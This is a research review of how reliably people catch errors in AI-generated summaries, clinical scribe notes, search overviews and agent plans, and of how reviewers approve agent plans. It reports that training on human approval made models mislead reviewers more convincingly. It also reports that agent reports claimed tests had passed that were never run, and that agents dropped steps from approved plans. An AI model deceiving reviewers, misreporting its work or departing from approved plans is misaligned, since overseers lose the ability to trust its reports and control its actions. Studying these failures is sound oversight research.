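These figures include changes in both directions, but most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim firmer as to make it more tentative. Some of the changes would be too slight to affect a decision. Asking the models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it. Human writers also exaggerate. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of scientific findings became exaggerated as people passed them on through the media.

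The changes can accumulate when a model paraphrases its own paraphrase. In the radiology task, a version of Claude 4.5 had made 20% of sentences firmer after one rewrite and 40% after five. At the 20% rate, a passage of ten such sentences would have an 89% chance of containing at least one firmer sentence, if each sentence changed independently. The researchers chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained expressions such as "suggests", so ordinary reports may have fewer hedges to lose. The experiment also used single sentences, and a model that condenses a whole report might drop more hedges or fewer.

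To check the judging model, Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare 240 pairs of texts. They often disagreed about which text was more certain, even though they had both texts in front of them and knew what to look for. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judging model matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did, but because people agreed so little, many of the changes it counted are debatable.

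A reader who has only the summary is much worse off. If "I'm not sure" makes most people unwilling to rely on an answer, a hedge in the source might prompt some readers to check the claim. If the model leaves the hedge out of the summary, they have no reason to check that claim more than any other.

### Length

A longer summary gives readers more context and more chances to notice a contradiction, but also more to check. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether length affects how well people judge a model's reasoning. Twenty-four professionals read 15 problems adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, which some employers use to assess reasoning. For each problem, they saw ChatGPT's analysis and yes-or-no conclusion and judged whether the response was correct.

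The researchers planted an error in seven of the 15 responses by changing the conclusion and leaving the analysis intact. They then divided the responses into short, medium and long groups. The table shows their statistical model's estimates, along with false alarm rates and sensitivity calculated from those estimates.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 25% | 54% | 31% |
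| 95% interval for the catch rate | 13–42% | 36–71% | 17–49% |
| False alarm rate (derived) | 28.5% | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Sensitivity, d′ (derived) | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Participants seem to have done best with medium-length responses, and with short ones they were no better than chance at telling right from wrong. This is weak evidence about length because the intervals are wide and overlap. More importantly, the researchers sorted responses to different problems by word count instead of varying the length of the same response. Only seven responses were wrong, so each length group contained two or three wrong ones on average, and one unusually easy or hard problem could produce the whole pattern.

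The responses were also reasoning, not summaries, and the longest had only 150 words. The analysis still supported the original conclusion, so a careful reader could catch the error by noticing that the analysis did not match the conclusion given. A summary that misreports its source usually contains no such contradiction.

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations and found that people were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, even though the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Similarly, the evaluators in Portugal valued long answers, and AI explanations increased acceptance in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. If the same is true of summaries, a longer one may seem more reliable without being so. But a longer summary can also omit less, and none of these experiments measured that benefit.

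### Training for approval

Developers often train language models on people's judgments of their responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people say which responses they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. If people prefer confident text or overlook its errors, this training can reward convincing responses as well as accurate ones.

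Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of language-model responses and another group mark their errors. False statements and misrepresentations lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did. Ratings of quality and assertiveness were strongly correlated, at 0.68. That could mean that people like assertive responses, that better responses sound more assertive, or that people hear assertiveness in responses they already like.

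Hosking and colleagues then compared Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, with Command, which had learned from preference ratings in a different way. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The models differed in other ways too, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary. They also note that Command shows a model can earn good ratings without sounding as assertive.

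Wen and colleagues tested the effect of RLHF more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They had models answer questions about long passages and write programs, both before and after RLHF, and asked people to judge the answers within 3 to 10 minutes. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

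This experiment shows that training for approval can make errors harder to catch even when people are looking for them. It used answers and programs rather than summaries, and the models are now old. The training could change anything about an answer that made people accept it, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from a more confident tone. Everyone also worked under a time limit, and some of the errors might have been easy to catch with more time.

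More recent evidence is less direct. In 2026, Belem and colleagues found a bias toward certainty in most of the models they tested, which is the kind of change Hosking and colleagues feared. But Belem and colleagues did not compare models before and after training on human preferences, so their results do not show where the bias comes from. Models may also learn it from news articles and other human writing in their training data.

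### Limited time

Time pressure can lower the catch rate by making readers check fewer statements or by making them check each one less carefully. If s is the share of statements that a reader checks, h is the catch rate for errors in those statements, and g is the catch rate for errors in the rest, then

overall catch rate = s × h + (1 − s) × g

Checking a smaller share of a summary's statements can greatly reduce the share of errors a reader catches, even if each check is just as good. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants with the full article took about 46 seconds for each correct judgment and caught about 74% of errors. At that pace, a reader with five minutes can check six or seven statements. If the reader catches 74% of the errors in those statements and 25% of the errors in the rest because they sound wrong, the overall catch rate is about 57% for a summary of ten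 statements and 36% for one of 30.

To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give groups different amounts of time with the same summaries and record which statements each person checked. The experiments with time limits described earlier gave everyone the same limit. Comparing people who happened to read quickly with those who read slowly would not separate the effects, because noticing something odd can itself make a person slow down.

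In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop and colleagues varied the time pressure on people solving logic puzzles with different kinds of AI assistance. Time pressure changed how people used the assistance and made some kinds more beneficial than others. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used it differently from those who did not. Advice on how to present AI output may therefore not carry over from relaxed to hurried users. However, a logic puzzle contains everything needed to check an answer, while checking a summary requires going to another document, which is probably the first step a hurried reader skips.

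An eye-tracking experiment suggests how to tell whether people miss errors because they look less or because they judge worse what they see. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes how ten specialists read 60 breast-screening examinations with and without AI prompts. On cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the specialists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. They also searched the images differently when the prompts were wrong, so at least part of the loss may have come from where they looked. The experiment was small, contained unusually many AI errors and did not vary time pressure, but the same method would work for people reading a summary beside its source.

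Heavy workloads could have similar effects. Oliveira and colleagues report that their evaluators relied more on surface impressions as tasks became denser, though the kind of task also changed. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads.

### Experience and deference

Most of these experiments used volunteers. Some of the clearest evidence on whether professionals do better comes from radiology, where the reader has both the source, a medical image, and the AI's conclusion about it.

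Sánchez summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
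|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups performed about equally well. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but even they were wrong more than half the time. Without the same radiologists' unaided ratings of the same mammograms, we can't tell how much the correct suggestions helped and how much the wrong ones did harm. Sánchez also notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems used in practice, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

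In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on the most experienced group.

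In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, wrong AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases. Advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging were about as accurate with wrong output as with correct output. These experiments suggest that experience reduces deference to AI, but their results differ on whether experience can eliminate it. That probably depends on how difficult the case is and how much the reader trusts the system.

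People also defer to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Someone who follows a faulty summary may therefore be responding as they would to a colleague's faulty briefing.

Training people about AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unmodified advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done even worse without the course.

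## Surveys and records of review in everyday work

Outside experiments, nobody tells readers that a summary may contain planted errors, and an error they miss can do harm. Much of the evidence on how people review AI text at work comes from doctors who use AI scribes. These products draft a clinical note from the audio of a consultation, and the doctor then corrects and signs it.

### How often the drafts are wrong

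In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and audited the 565 notes they produced. The consultations were recordings, simulations and scripts, not live appointments. A language model searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors. Two models then reviewed the 5,898 that seemed important, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 errors remained, in 177 of the notes (31.3%). The scribes had no patient records, which might have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

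In one consultation, a doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. The invented allergy could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the scribes also described physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. A doctor who reads such a note carefully should know at once that no examination happened, but may not remember the exact words of a prescription or an answer about allergies.

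The panel's strict standard probably makes 31.3% a low estimate. In a sample of 115 notes, the share with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5% when Fox and colleagues used a lenient standard, under which a model kept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. Two clinicians separately checked small samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. They upheld 32 of the 33 errors that the panel had accepted, but they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be genuine. They may have agreed in some cases because of a tendency to accept any error that someone points out.

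The audit did not measure how many of these errors a doctor would have caught before signing. That number matters for policy as well as for patients, because British regulators rely on the doctor's review in their reasoning for not classing a scribe that summarizes consultations as a medical device.

### What doctors say they find

In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025, 141 of whom used an AI scribe. Of these users, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of their notes. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, while 14% rated them significant to critical. 41% said they correct nearly all of their notes, and 16% said they correct 10% or fewer.

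The article also reports that 57% "corrected errors often or almost always", which is ambiguous. If it means that they often correct notes, at least 36 of the 141 doctors do so without often finding errors, since only 45 reported errors often or always. Much of their editing would then be for style or missing detail. If it means that they usually correct the errors they find, about four in ten doctors often leave errors in notes after noticing them.

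Neither reading gives a catch rate, because doctors can report only the errors they notice. If false alarms are rare,

share of notes with a reported error = share of notes with an error × chance that the doctor notices one

If a doctor reports errors in 20% of notes and 31.3% of notes contain an error, the doctor notices errors in about 64% of the faulty notes. If 96.5% contain an error, as under the lenient standard, the share falls to about 21%. A doctor who signed every note without reading it would report no errors and might sincerely recommend the product.

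The number of notes makes careful checking difficult. Of the 141 users, 92 see at least 26 patients a day. If such a doctor used a scribe for every patient and the rates from the audit applied, six to eight of the day's notes would contain an error by the strict standard. Yet 80% of the users said scribes reduce the time they spend on documentation. Blease and colleagues point out that correcting a draft can be quicker than writing a note from scratch. They also caution that these early adopters may be more favorable toward the technology than most doctors.

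Doctors can report more errors when asked to assess particular notes. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues describe, physicians evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. So doctors who were at the consultation notice some omissions, but the pilot had no independent count of the ones they missed.

### What clinicians change and criticize

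Edit logs record what clinicians actually changed, so they don't depend on unreliable memory. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at a California medical center, dated from September 2024 to August 2025. They grouped the changes into 713 edits and gave each edit every label that applied.

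| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Medical or everyday wording | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

These clinicians changed clinical content as well as wording. One edit, for example, changed a dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. But such changes do not always correct errors. A doctor who replaces "epilepsy" with "refractory focal epilepsy" may be adding a detail from the patient's history that nobody mentioned during the appointment. The researchers compared drafts with final notes, not with recordings, so they could not distinguish corrections of the scribe's mistakes from such additions.

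Only 29 of the edits changed how certain a statement sounded, for instance from "due to" to "likely due to". Belem and colleagues found that language models often drop hedges when they rewrite medical text, so one might expect more of these edits. Perhaps the scribes preserved most hedges, or perhaps clinicians seldom noticed a missing one; the log would look the same in either case. The sample also does not include drafts that clinicians signed unchanged, so their number cannot be determined from it.

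Written comments can show what a reviewer objected to. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of patients' earlier notes. The physicians tested the tool on recent patient records in August and September 2024, before their hospital system deployed it, so they knew their job was to evaluate it.

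Seventy-one of the comments contained praise. Forty-six mentioned missing information, 20 mentioned confusing information, and only five mentioned fabricated or otherwise wrong information. One physician noticed that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarized notes mentioned it. Physicians can evidently notice omissions when they have the source and someone asks for their opinion.

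Readers may have reported more omissions than fabrications because the tool omitted more than it invented, so the difference doesn't show that they catch omissions more reliably. The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only a few thousand words at a time. This limit sometimes kept whole notes out of a summary, and readers complained about it in 27 comments. Newer models accept far longer records. Kahl and colleagues state that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, but their counts cannot test this because nobody independently listed the errors in each summary.

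One of the five reported errors concerned a narrowed heart valve. According to the physician's comment, the original note called the condition severe and the summary called it moderate. The article's discussion reverses the two. One version must be wrong, so the article's authors and reviewers missed a distortion of the kind under study.

### The strongest evidence that review works

O'Kane and colleagues write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* by Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) and are the share of notes with at least one such error. Zhou's team randomly selected 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016. Students listened to the recordings repeatedly to produce accurate transcripts, which the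 team used to count the errors at each stage.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After editing by a professional transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician reviewed and signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Professional transcriptionists therefore corrected 106 of the 121 notes that review cleared of clinically significant errors. They had not met the patients, so being present at the consultation cannot explain their success. They had the recordings, and their job was to compare text with speech.

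The physicians then roughly halved the number of remaining errors, from 41 to 21. They had dictated the words themselves, an advantage that few readers of AI summaries have. But a professional had already missed the remaining errors, and the physicians may have trusted the transcriptionists to have fixed the notes. Half of the physicians also took about a day or longer to sign a note after getting it back, and may have forgotten some details by then.

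Some physicians apparently signed notes without reading them closely. When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they leave a conspicuous blank marked with question marks. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these blanks, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant.

These results are stronger evidence for carefully comparing a note with the recording than for relying on a doctor's signature. A doctor who uses an AI scribe usually has to do the transcriptionist's work as well. The errors may also be harder to see, because a language model's wrong dose usually fits the sentence around it, whereas speech-recognition software can write "cereal" for "serial", which looks odd in a medical note. But some speech-recognition errors were just as fluent, such as a "no" that the software inserted before "distal biliary obstruction". Zhou and colleagues do not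 report separately how often reviewers caught these fluent errors.

### Who opens the sources

People who use search engines have no professional duty to check what they read. For *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. Users clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without one.

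A later analysis of the same data by Pew researchers, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), found that these differences persisted after accounting for the wording of the search and each person's habits. A randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, described in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), found that the summaries themselves reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

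The 1% figure is a rough measure of checking. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary and collected the summaries in April, so some differed from what users had seen. Many people had no need to check, such as those who only wanted a shop's opening hours. Others may have gone to a site they already trusted without using a link on the page. But these gaps would have to be enormous for the true share who opened a cited source to be near half.

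Readers who skip the sources miss errors. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected Google's AI summaries for 40 days in March and April 2026 and used software to compare 98,020 claims with the pages cited for them. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4% conflicted with the cited pages, and another 7% were not addressed in the text the software retrieved from those pages. If the researchers analyzed all of the roughly 7,600 summaries they found, the average summary made about 13 claims, one or two of which lacked support. Some of the unsupported claims may still be true, but readers have to open the pages to tell which claims are supported.

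Links may influence readers who never open them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which reference links increased people's trust in AI search results even when the links were incorrect or invented.

### Checking within a conversation

Chatbot logs preserve the replies in which users question an answer. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used a language model to classify 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, app or piece of code.

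In conversations with an artifact, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. However, they were 14.7 points more likely to clarify what they wanted. The differences in checking are probably not due to chance, because with samples of this size even the smallest is at least twice its standard error, if the conversations are independent.

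Anthropic suggests that a finished-looking product may discourage questions, but it also offers less worrying explanations. Factual accuracy matters less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and users can test an app or show a draft to a colleague without telling Claude. The analysis does not report documents separately from code, so it gives only weak evidence about how people read polished documents. It also excluded brief exchanges, so the data would not include someone who asked for a summary, copied it and left. Such users may check the least.

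### Obtaining an answer key

Zhou and colleagues could measure how well physicians reviewed their ordinary notes because they had the recording, the draft and the signed version of each one. With the same three records, researchers could measure how many of an AI scribe's errors doctors catch in daily practice, without telling the doctors to look for them. But O'Kane and colleagues note that scribes differ in whether they keep recordings, and that guidance favors automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it also removes the best evidence for checking whether a note is accurate.

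Fox and colleagues propose asking clinicians to review notes that the team has already audited. The study would then have a list of known errors, but the reviewers would not have met the patients or be responsible for their care. A hospital could get closer to ordinary practice by keeping recordings for a random sample of consenting patients and comparing them with the signed notes.

Repeating such an audit could also show whether review gets worse over time. Participants at a workshop held by the British medicines regulator warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. An hour-long experiment cannot test this, because the habit may take months to develop.

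## What the evidence implies for people who approve AI plans from summaries

AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Many write a plan first and ask a person to approve it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs in which the user decides once on an abstract plan instead of being prompted before every step. The coding agent Devin, for example, asks users to approve its plan and, later, the finished code.

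People may not read much of a long plan. One practitioner interviewed for *Waypoint* (2026), a project on planning with coding agents, would read at most one page before accepting a plan. Another barely reviewed the finished code, explaining, "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". For them, a summary of the plan may be the only text they check.

A reviewer can approve a flawed plan because the summary omits the flaw or because the reviewer overlooks it. Suppose an agent proposes 60 steps for moving a clinic's appointment records to a new system. Its summary reads: "Back up the records, copy them across, check the copy and close the old system." In the full plan, step 41 deletes the backup before step 44 checks the copy. A reviewer who knew this would probably object, but the summary doesn't mention the deletion. If it did, the reviewer would still have to notice that the deletion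 comes too early.

### Experiments on whole plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge full plans. Its 248 participants worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5-Turbo on six simulated everyday tasks. The agent's plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Of the participants, 127 saw the plans as the agent wrote them, and 121 could edit them first. Everyone then said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

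The table shows how the 127 people who could not edit the plans judged them, calculated from the percentages that He and colleagues report. The last column shows how often the agent then completed the task correctly without help.

| Task | Researchers' grade for the plan | Readers who distrusted it | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 16% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 16% | 78% |
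| Television repair booking | Flawed | 6% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 5% | 95% |
| Flight booking | Sound | 14% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% |

These readers distrusted flawed and sound plans equally often, in 48 of 381 judgments (13%) of each kind. By that count, their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell the two apart, was zero.

The count is a little unfair to readers, because it uses the researchers' grades, while readers were asked about outcomes. People who trusted the credit card plan were usually right, and those who distrusted the plan for Japan were nearly always right. The currency plan is the clearest test. It put two transactions into one step, although the tutorial had explained that the agent could perform only one action per step. The plan failed every time, but only 16% of readers distrusted it.

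Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Between 10% and 13% of this group completed the currency task correctly, which nobody did with the original plan. But editing also damaged sound plans. The alarm task succeeded 89–95% of the time with the original plan and 75–82% when people could change it. One participant said they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

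In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted errors in plans for longer writing tasks. Each of 214 people reviewed five plans, of which one contained a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one had irrelevant steps. Participants saw each plan with a draft based on it, and rated how ready both were. Some then had to answer a question about the plan before giving a final rating.

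Asking people to identify an assumption behind one of the steps reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to their mental effort. Asking what would happen if a key step failed or changed worked less well, although participants found that question more helpful. Asking both questions brought no extra benefit. Each kind of error appeared in a different task, so the experiment cannot show whether missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones.

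### Experiments on single actions and finished work

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of its plans. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because they may also reject a sound plan after changing their minds or to get more detail. If 5% of plans had a serious flaw and users caught every one, they would still have to reject 36% of the sound plans to reach 39% overall.

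Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, though testers who got through that many may have approved requests quickly from the start. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

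Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It reported no false alarm rate for the testers or the software in this experiment. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to comparing a summary with a full record. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's next action, which was unsafe in half the cases. In one scenario, a user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file, then asked to send the file to the auditor.

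Each participant used one of four displays. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but briefly summarized the combined effect of the relevant steps and linked to the evidence.

| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Linked summary |
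|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 45.0% | 56.7% | 67.5% | 75.8% |
| False alarm rate | 8.3% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ (derived) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Median seconds per decision | 16.3 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. People who saw only the short description approved 55% of the unsafe actions, but it showed neither the user's restriction nor the steps that broke it, so closer reading could not have revealed many of the problems. The linked summary may have helped further. Its adjusted advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the difference could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether they had the linked summary or the full log.

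The linked summaries were always correct, and they came from a separate monitoring program, not the agent. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. Such a test would be closer to what a reviewer faces when reading an agent's account of its own plan.

Other experiments concern finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants could read the code, run it and question the agent, and they knew the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

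None of these experiments tests the whole task of approving a long plan from a summary. A direct test would have reviewers judge the same plans, some of them flawed, from the summary, the full plan or both, and would record how often they caught flaws and raised false alarms. The experiments also don't measure how often a plan's summary leaves out a serious flaw.

### A worked example

Without a direct test, the reading studies can support only a rough estimate. They indicate that readers rarely notice what a summary leaves out, and that they overlook many of the errors it does show. For a plan, the two losses combine:

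share of flawed plans stopped = q × h + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the chance that the summary reveals the flaw, h is the reviewer's catch rate for revealed flaws, and r is the share of all other plans that the reviewer rejects. The last term covers cases where the reviewer rejects a plan with a hidden flaw for an unrelated reason.

As an illustration, suppose 5% of plans have a serious flaw, q is 50%, h is 40% and r is 5%. The value of h matches the catch rate of people who checked answers with an AI explanation in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The other values are guesses.

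Of 1,000 plans, 50 are flawed. The summary reveals the flaw in 25 of them, and the reviewer catches 10 of those. The reviewer also rejects about one of the 25 plans with hidden flaws, so about 11 flawed plans (22.5%) are rejected in total. Of the 950 sound plans, the reviewer rejects about 48. That leaves about 941 approved plans, of which 39 (4.1%) are flawed. Review lowers the share of flawed plans from 5% to 4.1%, and about four in five of the rejected plans are sound.

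The next table shows results for different levels of summary completeness and reviewer skill. Each cell gives the share of flawed plans the reviewer stops, then the share of approved plans that are flawed.

| | Summary reveals 25% of flaws | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 40% of revealed flaws | 14%; 4.6% | 22.5%; 4.1% | 37%; 3.4% | 40%; 3.2% |
| Reviewer catches 80% | 24%; 4.1% | 42.5%; 3.1% | 73%; 1.5% | 80%; 1.1% |
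| Reviewer catches 100% | 29%; 3.8% | 52.5%; 2.6% | 91%; 0.5% | 100%; 0% |

If summaries reveal only half of the flaws, even a reviewer who catches every revealed flaw approves nearly half of the flawed plans. Improving either the summary or the reviewer also makes improving the other more useful. From the starting point, raising the reviewer's catch rate by ten percentage points stops another 5% of flawed plans, and revealing ten percentage points more of the flaws stops another 3.5%. If the reviewer catches 80% of revealed flaws, the same improvement in the summary stops another 7.5%.

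Greater suspicion would help less than the table might suggest. A reviewer with the same sensitivity (a d′ of about 1.4) who rejected 20% of the sound plans instead of 5% would catch about 71% of revealed flaws. This reviewer would stop about 23 of the 50 flawed plans instead of 11, but would also reject 190 sound plans instead of 48. By the researchers' grades, the average reader of He and colleagues' plans had no sensitivity at all. Such a reader would reject plans with revealed flaws only as often as sound plans (h equals r), so a more complete summary would make no difference.

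The value of q is the hardest to estimate. The closest evidence is about the reports that agents write after they finish. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with records of what coding agents did in thousands of real sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. This shows that the reports are highly selective, but it isn't an estimate of q, because many of the missing actions were probably routine and a short report could still mention everything important.

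Some reports also contained claims that the record of the agent's actions did not support. One claim was that all tests had passed, although the agent had searched the test files but never run them. A plan's summary could similarly describe a safeguard that the plan does not include, and a reviewer might approve the plan because of it. The formula above may therefore be too optimistic, because it counts flaws only as revealed or omitted.

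### Reasons to expect worse results

In most of the reading experiments, participants had a source that they could understand and that showed whether a statement was supported. But a full plan may be too technical for the person approving it, or rest on an unstated assumption. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used an agent that calculated how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

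A reviewer also sees a plan before it has produced any results that could reveal a mistake. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily recognized that code was faulty when a failed check exposed the defect. They resolved far fewer of the silent defects, which no failed check exposed, and every flaw in a plan is silent in this way until the agent acts. People can catch some problems later if they follow the agent's work. For the trip to Japan in He and colleagues' experiment, checking each action as the agent proposed it raised the success rate from 6% to 23% with the same plan. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), which includes a comparison with 16 people, likewise reports that users who took part in each step found errors that a review at the end would have missed.

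An agent may also depart from a plan after a person approves it. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a stated plan with the agent's actions, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. Many of these changes were probably harmless, since developers were no more likely to correct the code when the agent had departed further from its plan. Still, a reviewer who approves a plan because it includes a particular safeguard cannot be sure that the agent will implement that safeguard.

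Serious flaws in real plans are probably much rarer than the errors in most experiments, and people tend to be less willing to reject anything when errors are rare. In one experiment, half of the actions were unsafe, and participants caught 45% of the unsafe ones from short descriptions. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command, and they caught 13.6% of these commands. Rarity may explain part of this gap, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, displays and participants.

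Even at a fairly low error rate per plan, a reviewer who approves many plans will let some flawed ones through. With the inputs in the worked example, someone who reviews ten plans a day approves a flawed one about every two and a half days. Frequent requests may also wear down reviewers' attention, an effect developers call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider this fatigue a central weakness of approval systems.

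Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. Unclear approval requests, which did not show what the command would do, were another cause in 31 reports. Asking people to approve one plan instead of hundreds of commands should reduce the burden of reviewing, and the 39% rejection rate for plans is consistent with this.

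Time pressure would probably cause people to miss more errors. Wen and colleagues also found that training models on people's approval can make the models' wrong answers more convincing. If the same holds for plans, summaries written by such models may be especially hard to judge.

### Reasons to expect better results

Organizations can choose and train their reviewers. In the programming experiment, beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The advanced group had only seven people, but more experienced radiologists similarly deferred less to wrong AI suggestions. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

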